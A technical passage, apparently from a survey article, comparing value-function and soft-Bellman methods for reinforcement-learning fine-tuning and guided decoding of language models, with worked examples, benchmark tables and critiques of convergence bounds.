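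All these models are now out of date, and much of the later work keeps the soft Bellman equation but drops the value network. ShiQ does this, as does *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which takes its Q-values from the model's own logits.

### What a learned value function adds

Both teams argue that a value function helps with credit assignment, or working out which tokens made a response succeed or fail. How much it helps depends on λ. Suppose a four-step solution ends in a wrong answer because of a mistake in step 2, and V is accurate, at 0.8 before the mistake and 0.1 after it. The table shows how strongly each method would raise or lower the probability of each step at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero.

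| Step | V before | V after | One value per response | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | end, reward 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At λ = 0, nearly all the blame falls on the mistake. At λ = 1, the setting that DQO and OREO use, the correct first step gets as much blame as the mistake. The blame on step 1 averages out over many solutions, because four in five solutions that pass through it succeed, and each success pushes the step up by 0.2. So at λ = 1 the value function reduces noise and keeps blame off the steps after the mistake, but locating the mistake requires averaging over many responses.

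The best λ seems to depend on how accurate V is. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduced scores by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH. Brown and colleagues found that 0.95 was close to the best value for KLQ on summaries and chat replies. Manvi and colleagues, whose value model also reads other solved attempts at the problem, trained with λ = 0, which they report is highly sample-efficient but fails without a sufficiently accurate value function.

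In examples from both papers, V falls after a mistake. In one GSM8K solution, the model wrote that two people had the same number of baseball cards when one had six more, and DQO's V fell from 0.67 to 0.10. It later rose to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong. In an OREO example, V fell from 0.82 to 0.39 after an incorrect sum. The trained policy's log-ratio should have shown the same drop, since the Bellman equation makes the two equal, but it barely changed.

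Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy can't express such differences well because it scores all tokens from the same internal features. A simpler explanation is that the policy had to change more. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.03, so to match a drop of 0.43, the policy would have to make the faulty step about 1.7 million times less likely than the base model does, which a short training run is unlikely to achieve.

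If V can detect mistakes that the policy still makes, it can help choose between partial answers. Wang and colleagues kept seven partial solutions at a time, sampled seven next steps for each, and retained the seven results with the highest V. This raised accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on MATH, but required generating up to 49 candidate steps for each step of the answer.

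### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra memory. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the critic is typically a full copy of the language model that outputs a single number. OREO's critic was also a separate network, and with the seven-billion-parameter model the team trained only a small set of added weights in it to save computation. KLQ attaches its value head to the policy network, which takes much less memory. Training also takes longer. With Gemma and Qwen2, DQO needed about eight hours on eight A100 processors, compared with six for DRO, four for DPO and one for rejection sampling.

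A more serious problem is that V may be wrong in just the places where it matters. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the true value of partial solutions by letting the model finish each one many times. The true values often jumped from one step to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. They trace this partly to the training target. With a single final reward and λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target R, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

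(1/T) Σ (V_t − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (V_t − V̄)²

where V̄ is the average prediction over the T tokens. The last term penalises any variation within the response. Over enough responses the true values still give the lowest loss, so this is a tendency in training and not a flaw in the optimum. Neighbouring states strengthen it, because they share almost all their text and produce nearly identical updates. Training the critic on just three well-separated positions per response cut its error by 11% to 36%, depending on how far through the response the team measured it. DQO and OREO probably face the same tendency, since their targets differ from R only by KL penalties that a β of 0.03 keeps small.

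An inaccurate V biases the policy's updates, and more data from the same policy doesn't remove the bias. Without V the updates are noisier, but noise does shrink as the batch grows. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, turn this trade-off into a formula for how well an update from B responses lines up with the true gradient:

alignment ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose a critic lowers ν from 1,000 to 100 but also lowers c from 1 to 0.8. With a batch of 64 responses, the alignment is 0.50 with the critic and 0.25 without it. With 4,096 responses, it is 0.79 with the critic and 0.90 without it. The two alignments are equal at a batch of 1,500 responses.

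Wei and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic and scores several answers to a prompt against one another. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. At about 1,000 responses per batch, GRPO did better than the version of PPO that relied most on its critic and matched the versions that relied less on theirs. On long computer-terminal tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO caught up only at 2,048 responses, the largest batch tested, though these results come from one training run per setting. The mathematics critics were trained in advance and received the correct answer and a worked solution as input, so a plain value head like KLQ's would probably have helped less.

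### Whether training needs one at all

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out that methods without critics give every token in a response the same credit, which is the argument for restoring critics. A model can still learn which tokens matter despite equal credit within each response, for the same reason that averaging works at λ = 1. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports direct evidence of this. As GRPO repeatedly updated the model on a fixed batch, the gap in value between the tokens it was making more likely and those it was making less likely grew steadily.

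The newest methods that fit the log-ratio to an advantage have dropped the value function. One reason, according to *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is that a learned V only approximates the value of the current policy and so biases the advantage. Their method treats the whole response as one action and estimates its advantage by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 43.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.2% for GRPO and 41.0% for the method of Yuan and colleagues. None of the methods compared had a separate value network, so the results don't show whether one would have helped.

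Long agent tasks are the hardest case for methods both with and without a critic. The usual argument for a critic is that sampling a group of responses to every prompt takes a lot of computation when each response takes minutes. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, objects that a critic is a second model that must be kept up to date as the policy changes, and derives an update that needs neither a critic nor a group. The update fits the log-ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the response, using a single response per prompt. This saves computation but doesn't remove the noise in a single final reward. In the terminal experiments of Wei and colleagues, PPO with a critic kept its lead up to larger batches than in mathematics, which suggests that this noise is an obstacle on long tasks.

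## Bellman methods that need no separate value network

KLQ, DQO and OREO train a value function alongside the policy, which takes memory and introduces additional errors. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid training one by summing the soft Bellman equation over a response, so that the intermediate values cancel. Only the prompt's value remains, and the methods try to estimate it with little computation.

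### One equation for a whole response

For the optimal policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals the token's advantage, r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). When we add this up over a response y to a prompt x, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = R(x,y) − V(x)

where R is the total reward. The left side needs only the probabilities that two models give to the response, and R comes from a test or a reward model. Only V(x) is unknown.

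A training method moves everything to one side and squares the result. Suppose β is 0.5, the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write the response, the prompt's value is 0.6 and the reward is 1. The residual is

0.5 × log 2 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.347 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.053

The negative sign means that the response isn't yet likely enough for its reward. Raising the probability ratio from 2 to 2.23 would bring the residual to zero, but so would raising the prompt's value to 0.653. We can't tell from one response whether the ratio or the value is wrong.

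Several responses to the same prompt together constrain V(x), because their probabilities must sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, which the reference model produces equally often. At β = 0.5, the correct V(x) is 0.717, and the equation gives the responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If we use the average reward of 0.5 as V(x) instead, the equation gives 1.36 and 0.18, which no policy can match because they sum to more than one. Minimising the squared residuals on a dataset with equal numbers of both responses then gives the better response a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.88.

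As in KLQ, an error in the value cancels on average only when the responses come from the current policy, so a method that learns from old data needs an accurate V(x).

### The four losses behind ShiQ

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), short for "shifted Q", takes the value from the language model's own logits. It starts from a naive loss and makes three changes to it.

The naive loss treats the logits as Q-values, written q here, and squares the error in the soft Bellman equation:

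[r(s,a) + β log Σ_b π_ref(b|s′) exp(q(s′,b)/β) − q(s,a)]²

The matching policy is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β), so generating text requires running both the reference model and the trained one. Initializing q with the base model's logits also gives a poor starting policy, proportional to π_ref^(1 + 1/β), which at β = 0.1 is the 11th power of the base model's probabilities.

The first change folds the reference policy into the logits, as Rafailov and colleagues do. With g = q/β + log π_ref, an ordinary softmax over g gives the policy, and the reference model is no longer needed for generation. The Bellman equation becomes

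βg(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + βv_g(s′)

where v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits in state s.

The second change concerns initialisation. If there is no reward and g starts as the base model's logits, the policy is already optimal and training should leave it alone. But the loss for each token is then β²[v_ref(s′) − v_ref(s)]², which is not zero, because pretraining leaves a free constant in each state. If v_ref is 12 in one state and 15 in the next, the error at β = 0.1 is 0.3, as large as a real reward might be. B-Coder had to train a value head to deal with this constant. ShiQ just subtracts the base model's own logits ℓ_ref and their v_ref:

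β[ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a)] = r(s,a) + β[v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)]

With no reward, both sides start at zero. Clavier and colleagues derive this from reward shaping, a 1999 result showing that the optimal policy stays the same if you add a function of the next state to the reward and subtract the same function of the current state.

This equation also explains why ShiQ needs no value network. The Q-function is now β(ℓ − ℓ_ref), and the value of a state is

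V(s) = β[v_ℓ(s) − v_ref(s)]

Suppose the base model gives two tokens logits of 2 and 0, and β is 0.5. Raising both logits by 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged but raises V(s) from 0 to 0.5. Raising only the first logit by 1 raises that token's probability from 0.88 to 0.95 and V(s) from 0 to 0.46. Adding the same constant to all of a state's logits never changes the policy, so ShiQ uses this extra degree of freedom to store the state's value.

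The third change avoids slow one-step updates by adding up the equation from each position t to the end of the response:

Σ_t [R − β log(π(y_≥t)/π_ref(y_≥t)) − V(s_t)]²

Here y_≥t is the response from token t onwards. OREO uses the same equation with a separate network for V. Since the equation holds for text from any source, neither method needs importance weights.

Because of this summing, a token's log-probability appears in the residual for its own position and in those for all earlier positions. At the start of training, every log-ratio and every V(s) is zero, so each residual equals the reward, and the gradient for the 500th token's log-probability is 500 times the gradient for the first. OREO avoids this by using the residual for position t to adjust only token t's log-probability.

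### What the ablations show

Clavier and colleagues tested all the changes except the first by leaving them out one at a time, using Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. They skipped the first because keeping the reference model for generation would have taken too much computation.

Without the correction for initialisation, the validation loss started higher and the final reward was lower. Without the sum over many steps, the model could barely learn from the final reward. But a version that kept only the residual at the prompt did as well as the full method.

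This last result is consistent with the theory. The paper proves that a policy is optimal if it satisfies the whole-response equation for every response the reference model could generate. Adding the equations at later positions doesn't change the optimum. They could in principle speed up learning, but they didn't noticeably do so with a single final reward.

### ShiQ against DPO and other methods

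In all of these comparisons, ShiQ learned from a fixed dataset. The simplest test had three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. At β = 0.5 and with a uniform reference, the best policy chooses them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. ShiQ found this policy even though the dataset was heavily skewed towards the worst option and only 5% to 10% of it was the best option. So did CoPG (contrastive policy gradient), a 2024 method that subtracts one response's whole-response equation from that of another response to the same prompt, which cancels V(x).

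DPO learned a different policy, but the test was unfavourable to it because the simulated judge always preferred the option with the higher reward. DPO assumes that the lower-reward option sometimes wins, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward.

In a second toy test, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid. ShiQ, DPO and CoPG all reached the goal when it held the only reward. When part of the reward lay at a square along the way, only ShiQ reliably collected both parts, because DPO and CoPG learn from a single score or preference for the whole path.

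The language-model experiments used Cohere's Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. On the dialogue data, ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at a similar distance from the base model, while DPO and DRO covered a narrower range of rewards. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chat responses, DPO's rewards were close to ShiQ's, but its KL divergence from the base model was much larger. ShiQ matched CoPG without requiring paired responses. The comparison with DRO does not show whether a value network helps, because Clavier and colleagues used a version of DRO without one. Each checkpoint's score came from 128 prompts.

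ShiQ had its clearest lead over CoPG and a multi-turn form of DPO on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns of conversation and receives a reward at each turn. However, the dataset had only 200 conversations, 40 of them for testing, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. A simplified version with one residual per turn did as well as full ShiQ, so the benefit probably came from attributing each reward to its turn rather than from values for single tokens.

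Clavier and colleagues also point out that squared residuals are biased when the next state is partly random. The next state is predictable when the language model adds a token but not when a human user replies, so the method would need changes for training on live conversations.

### TBRM: one squared residual per response

TBRM (trajectory Bellman residual minimisation), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps only the equation at the prompt. It reads the logits as soft Q-values, with the reference policy folded in, and minimises

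[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + βv(x) − R]²

(The paper divides everything inside the square by β.) This is nearly the same as ShiQ's prompt-only version, except that TBRM does not subtract v_ref(x). The omission matters little here because Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, so a base-model v(x) of 20 would count as a prompt value of only 0.04.

Such a small β makes it hard for the logits to represent a realistic prompt value. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time and a correct answer earns 1. With such a weak penalty, the optimal policy would solve it almost every time, and the soft value of the prompt is 0.995. v(x) would have to rise to about 498 to represent this value, and training is unlikely to move the logits that far. The learned value probably stays near zero, so training strongly raises the probability of correct responses and barely changes that of wrong ones. On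 fresh samples, the low learned value adds noise but no bias.

TBRM minimises its loss directly, with the prompt's value and the policy changing together. An alternating version instead holds the value fixed at its level from the previous round. Yuan and colleagues construct a two-action example in which the alternating version stays at a poor solution while TBRM finds the best one.

### What the convergence guarantee requires

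Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the optimal policy even if another policy wrote the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the trained policy falls short of the best possible KL-regularised return by at most

√( H · C · (β²ε + H²d/N) )

where H is the length of a response, N the number of responses, d the number of adjustable parameters and ε the gap between the loss that training reached and the lowest possible loss. C measures coverage.

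The proof first shows that the shortfall is at most twice the average residual, in units of reward, on text generated by either the optimal or the trained policy. It then bounds that average by the squared residuals on the recorded data, with C accounting for the difference between the two distributions of text.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives exactly the optimal soft Q-function. It also assumes that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the weights, and that the recorded responses are independent samples from one policy. C must be finite for every policy the model could represent, so the "arbitrary" off-policy data can come from any policy whose coverage is broad enough to include the text those policies might write.

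C is based on the ratio of a text's probability under a candidate policy to its probability under the data policy. This ratio is averaged over text that the candidate policy would write, and C is the largest such average over all positions and candidate policies. Yuan and colleagues stress that C compares policies state by state, whereas a comparison over whole responses would grow exponentially with length. For text, the two comparisons are equivalent because a state contains everything written so far. If the ratio averages 1.01 for each token, it compounds to about 145 over 500 tokens.

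The bound is also far too loose to predict results. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and responses of 2,048 tokens, it falls below 1 only after about 10^19 responses, even with perfect coverage and optimisation. The theorem does show that one residual per response is enough in principle to identify the right policy.

### TBRM's results in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on about 17,400 competition problems and compared TBRM with PPO and GRPO. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO used four, so they ran TBRM once with one response and once with four. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy over six benchmarks, in percent, and the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024.

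| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B average | 7B average | 7B on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 30.5 |

TBRM led by about one point of accuracy on average at each setting, though it scored lower on a few benchmarks. With one response per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast, because it had no critic to train. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, and at most 1.3 points less accurate.

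In Do and colleagues' experiments, TBRM trained stably only from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It collapsed with the other base models they tried, despite several changes of settings. Yuan and colleagues had tested only models from the same mathematics-specialised family, so their results don't contradict this. One possible cause of the collapses is noise from a prompt value that stays near zero.

An extension of TBRM from October 2026 tries to reduce this noise. It samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each residual the average residual of the others, which cancels the prompt's value. It also keeps a small weight on the original loss.

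### VIMPO: a value from the group's average reward

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, published in June, estimate the prompt's value by sampling. They use ordinary values, which count only the expected reward and leave out the KL penalties. The equation for each token then gains a KL term:

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β KL(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where KL(s) is the divergence between the policy and the reference over the next token. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the left side is zero, as an advantage should be. Adding up over the response gives

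Σ [β log(π/π_ref) − β KL(s)] = R − V(x)

Since V(x) is now the average reward the policy earns on the prompt, one can estimate it by Monte Carlo, using the mean reward of a group of sampled responses. VIMPO's value loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. VIMPO treats the KL term as a constant when computing gradients, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by changing that term instead of learning from the reward.

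In the example with two responses, the optimal policy earns 0.881 on average and its KL penalty is 0.164. For the better response, the left side of VIMPO's condition is 0.283 − 0.164 = 0.119, which equals 1 − 0.881, so the condition agrees with the soft one. Over several tokens the two conditions can differ, because VIMPO chooses each token without counting the KL penalties at later tokens. The difference should be small with the β of 0.0005 that Kang and colleagues used.

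VIMPO combines the value loss with a PPO-style update. Each token's advantage in that update is the left side of the token equation, rescaled across the batch. Only the value loss uses the reward directly. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so all the advantages are initially zero. Later they are positive for tokens that have gained more probability than average, so the PPO-style update amplifies changes that the value loss started.

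Kang and colleagues compared VIMPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and sampling eight responses per prompt. In a second pair of runs, they flipped 25% of the correctness labels.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
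| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, noisy rewards | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, noisy rewards | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO did better on every benchmark, and its lead was wider with noisy rewards. Kang and colleagues suggest that the PPO-style update is less sensitive to wrong labels because it doesn't use them directly. But the noisy runs stopped after 200 steps, while the clean ones ran to the end of training, so VIMPO's faster early learning could account for part of the wider gap.

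In an ablation, the policy learned more slowly when trained with the value loss alone than with the full method. Adding the PPO-style update raised training accuracy the most, but it also moved the policy much further from the reference, so the gain may come as much from larger steps as from better credit for single tokens. Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two coefficients but not GRPO's learning rate, so GRPO with a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap. They ran each experiment with one random seed and did not compare VIMPO with PPO. The exact KL term also requires the full next-token distributions of both models, which takes a lot of computation with large models or long responses.

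### Advantage Matching: a baseline from the other responses

Advantage Matching, which Do and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from a slightly different theorem, that a policy is optimal if and only if β times its log-ratio equals its own soft advantage for every state and token. The method estimates the current policy's advantage, holds that estimate fixed, and moves the log-ratio towards it. On fresh samples, the gradient equals that of the KL-regularised objective, so here too value learning and policy-gradient training coincide.

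For language models, the baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first is compared with an average of 1/3 and gets an advantage of 2/3. VIMPO would include the response itself in the average, which gives an advantage of 1/2. For a given group size, the two advantages always differ by the same factor, so the choice between them matters little. The factor is 4/3 here and 16/15 with the 16 responses that Do and colleagues sampled.

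The software that generates responses runs a separate copy of the model, whose probabilities differ slightly from those of the model in training. To correct for this, the method gives each response an importance weight, which tends to shrink as the response gets longer. If each token contributes a factor of 0.999, a 1,000-token response gets a weight of 0.37. Long responses therefore count for less. Do and colleagues observe that this encourages shorter reasoning.

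The following averages, in percent, cover six mathematics benchmarks and five code benchmarks. The last column gives results with an added loss on human or other pre-existing solutions.

| Base model and task | Before training | Best GRPO variant | Advantage Matching | With solutions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mathematics | 17.8 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 35.7 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
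| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 60.7 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, code | 63.7 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 |

Advantage Matching beat the best GRPO variant by one or two points each time. Adding solutions made little difference to these models, but it raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 43.2% to 45.3%. Do and colleagues suggest that the mathematics model's own reasoning was closer in style to the added solutions.

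It is less clear how the added loss works. As written, it multiplies each solution's loss by the solution's probability under the current policy. A 500-token solution with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10^−23, so it would have almost no effect on training. The implementation presumably rescales this weight. The derivation also assumes that the optimal policy assigns each recorded solution a probability close to one, which can't hold for problems with several valid solutions.

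Another comparison suggests caution about gaps of this size. Replacing the plain average reward with a soft baseline, which includes the KL penalties, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 43.2% to 41.5%. With β at 0.001, a log-ratio of 20 changes the baseline by only 0.02. It would be surprising if such a small change lowered the score by 1.7 points, so part of the drop may be chance.

### How the choices compare

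| Method | Source of the prompt's value | Responses needed per prompt | Use of old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiQ | Change in the logits since the start | 1 | Sound if coverage is good |
| TBRM | The current logits | 1 | Sound if coverage is good |
| VIMPO | Mean reward of the group | Several | Needs fresh samples |
| Advantage Matching | Mean reward of the other responses | Several | Needs importance weights |

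For the problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, ShiQ starts with a prompt value of zero, TBRM with perhaps 0.04, and the two sampling methods with about 0.1. All of these are far below the soft value, which is 0.995 at β = 0.002. Sampling accurately estimates how well the current policy does, which reduces noise during training on fresh responses, but it doesn't estimate the soft value that the whole-response equation requires on old data. Reading the value from the logits can in principle give that soft value, but only if training moves the logits far enough, which is easier with a larger β.

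Sampling also provides no reward signal when every response in a group earns the same reward, because all the differences from the mean are zero. ShiQ and TBRM can still learn from a prompt that the model always solves, although they gain little from it.

There is little evidence on how well these methods learn from old data. Clavier and colleagues trained ShiQ only on fixed datasets, and it worked. Yuan and colleagues present TBRM as an off-policy method but sampled new responses from the current policy at every step. Do and colleagues ran TBRM offline, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 39.1%, up from 33.6% before training but below the 41.0% that TBRM reached with fresh samples. VIMPO needs fresh samples for both of its losses because the group's mean reward has to reflect the current policy. Advantage Matching can correct for responses from a different policy if the developer knows the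 probability that policy assigned to them, but it still learns from the old policy's advantage.

All four methods lose some ability to assign credit to individual tokens. TBRM and Advantage Matching give every token in a response the same weight in the update, so like GRPO they must average over many responses to locate a mistake. VIMPO's value loss has the same limitation, and its token-level update can only build on differences that this averaging has already produced. ShiQ has a separate residual for each position and can use rewards that arrive midway, which helped in the grid test. But when the only reward came at the end, its residuals within the response made no measurable difference.

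## Keeping the base model frozen and learning values beside it

Most of the methods so far store what they learn in the language model's own weights. But the optimal policy is π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), rescaled to sum to one, so π_ref and Q can come from separate models. The base model supplies π_ref and stays unchanged, while a second, often much smaller model supplies Q. To choose each token, the system adds Q/β to the base model's log-probabilities and samples from the result. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a family of methods that add a score in this way, and they differ mainly in how they define or estimate it.

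### Soft values from the base model's own samples

Text generation has two properties that make the second model easy to train. The chosen token fully determines the next state, and the reward usually comes only at the end. As shown earlier, repeatedly substituting the Bellman equation into the formula for V then gives

V(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)]

Here R is the final reward and the expectation is over the base model's continuations from s.

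The right-hand side contains neither the optimal policy nor any later value. To estimate it, one samples many completions of a partial text from the base model, scores them and fits a model to the scores. This is supervised learning with a fixed target, whereas the targets in Q-learning move during training. The reward also updates the estimates at every position at once.

The formula fails when the next state is partly random. Suppose a conversation earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on a user's reply that the model can't influence. The true value is 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the formula gives 0.93 because it treats the reply as something the policy could influence.

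### How Q♯ trains its value model

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯* (read "Q-sharp"), built a training method on this formula. Their value model predicts the distribution of rewards that the base model would earn after a given token. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the distribution reduces to a single number p, the chance that the base model will finish correctly. The sampling rule is then

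π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) [1 + p(s,a)(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The value model doesn't depend on β, so a developer can change the strength of the guidance without retraining.

For mathematics, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from the base model and marked each one correct or incorrect. They dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and trained the value model to predict the mark from every position in the remaining solutions.

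A value model trained only on this data may become unreliable once it starts to steer the base model, because steering leads to texts that the base model rarely writes. In a second round, the guided model begins each solution and the base model takes over at a random position. Only the positions after the switch enter the dataset, because the mark reflects the base model's own continuation only at those positions. This round added about one percentage point of accuracy on validation problems, and further rounds added little.

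The paper proves that a version of this procedure approaches the optimal KL-regularised policy. With right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving out constants, the average shortfall over K rounds is at most

A · ( √(H·c·L/K) + m·L/K )

where A is the vocabulary size, H the response length and L a measure of how complex the value model is. The base model's ability enters through c, the average of (1 − p)/p, and m, the largest value of 1/p. The proof assumes that some setting of the value model gives the correct probabilities, which is weaker than what most proofs about Q-learning need.

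The bound is too loose to predict results. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 500-token responses, and c and L both equal to one, it falls below 1 only after about eight trillion rounds. The version of the algorithm in the proof also picks a uniformly random token at each switch, which the practical version doesn't do. Those random tokens would disrupt almost any real text.

### Controlled decoding and the average reward

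*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method that uses the same sampling rule with a different value. Its "prefix scorer" predicts the average reward of the base model's completions of a partial text. One way to train the scorer is to regress on the final rewards of sampled responses. The other uses a Bellman target, which averages the scorer's own predictions over the base model's next tokens, so the training text can come from any source.

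The average reward from a state is its value if the base model continues alone. But the system will keep steering, so a state can be worth much more than its average. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05.

| Value of the branch | Left | Right |
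|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Soft value at β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Soft value at β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty is weak enough for the policy to pick out the rare success, so the right branch is worth seven times as much as the left. If the base model finds both branches equally likely, the optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time, but controlled decoding does so only 38% of the time. As β approaches zero, controlled decoding always goes left and earns 0.1.

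Zhou and colleagues add that controlled decoding can also end up further from the base model than the optimal policy does in this example. Their calculation leaves out the choice of the rare success on the right, which adds log 20, or about 3, to the optimal policy's KL divergence. The claim therefore holds only if the base model is more than 20 times as likely to go right as left.

This failure can't occur with right-or-wrong rewards, because the soft value then rises with p. Both methods therefore rank tokens in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favor the higher-ranked ones. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, and then succeeds 20% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B. The table gives the probability of choosing B.

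| β | Soft value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The soft rule levels off at 0.25 because the policy can still steer towards a correct answer after choosing A. With exact values, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate on the prompt. Controlled decoding has no such limit, and it moves further from the base model than the reward requires.

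### What guidance achieves

The Q♯ experiments used Llama models from 2024, with a one-billion-parameter value model guiding an eight-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one sampled answer per problem.

| Base model and test | Base alone | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
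| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

The methods differ most clearly in KL divergence, as the two-token example would suggest. Q♯'s lead in accuracy is at most 11 problems on either test, and chance could explain the lead in any single row. Zhou and colleagues also varied β for both methods on GSM8K, and Q♯ gave the better trade-off between accuracy and divergence.

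These gains are far below what exact values would give. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would solve a problem more than 99% of the time even if the base model solved it only 1% of the time, so errors in the value model must account for most of the remaining mistakes. These errors can also grow as generation proceeds. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes occasionally erasing generated tokens and continuing from an earlier point, and proves that this can limit the damage under a particular model of the errors.

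As with B-Coder, choosing among finished answers helped more than changing how the model wrote them. When the Q♯ value model picked the best of eight unguided solutions, accuracy was 85.9% for Llama 3 on GSM8K and 54.0% for Llama 3.1 on MATH, well above the guided single answers. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which requires no value model, did about as well on GSM8K and better on MATH (57.0%). However, eight solutions take far more computation than one guided solution, and guidance still raised the majority-vote scores by two to three points.

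Mudgal and colleagues found a similar pattern for chat. Replies guided one token at a time were little more helpful or harmless than those from the training-based baselines. A blockwise version, which samples several continuations of up to 32 tokens and keeps the one with the highest value, did much better. Longer blocks generally gave a better trade-off, and choosing the best of many complete replies was better still. The scorers were noisy, identifying the preferred reply in about 63% of pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal.

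Guidance worked most strikingly on a synthetic puzzle in which several paths lead out from the centre of a graph and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches GPT-2 to pick a first step at random and follow that path, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time. The policy-gradient method REINFORCE did not correct this shortcut, while Q♯ raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Controlled decoding did equally well, so the benefit came from learning values in a separate model, not from using soft values in particular.

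### A language model that proposes actions

Ordinary Q-learning becomes practical again if the base model first narrows the choice to a few sensible actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song et al., 2024) tests this on text games in which each action is a short phrase such as "go to a room". At each step, a frozen Qwen-1.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters proposes five actions. A small network on top of BERT, an older language model, estimates their Q-values, and the system samples one action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β).

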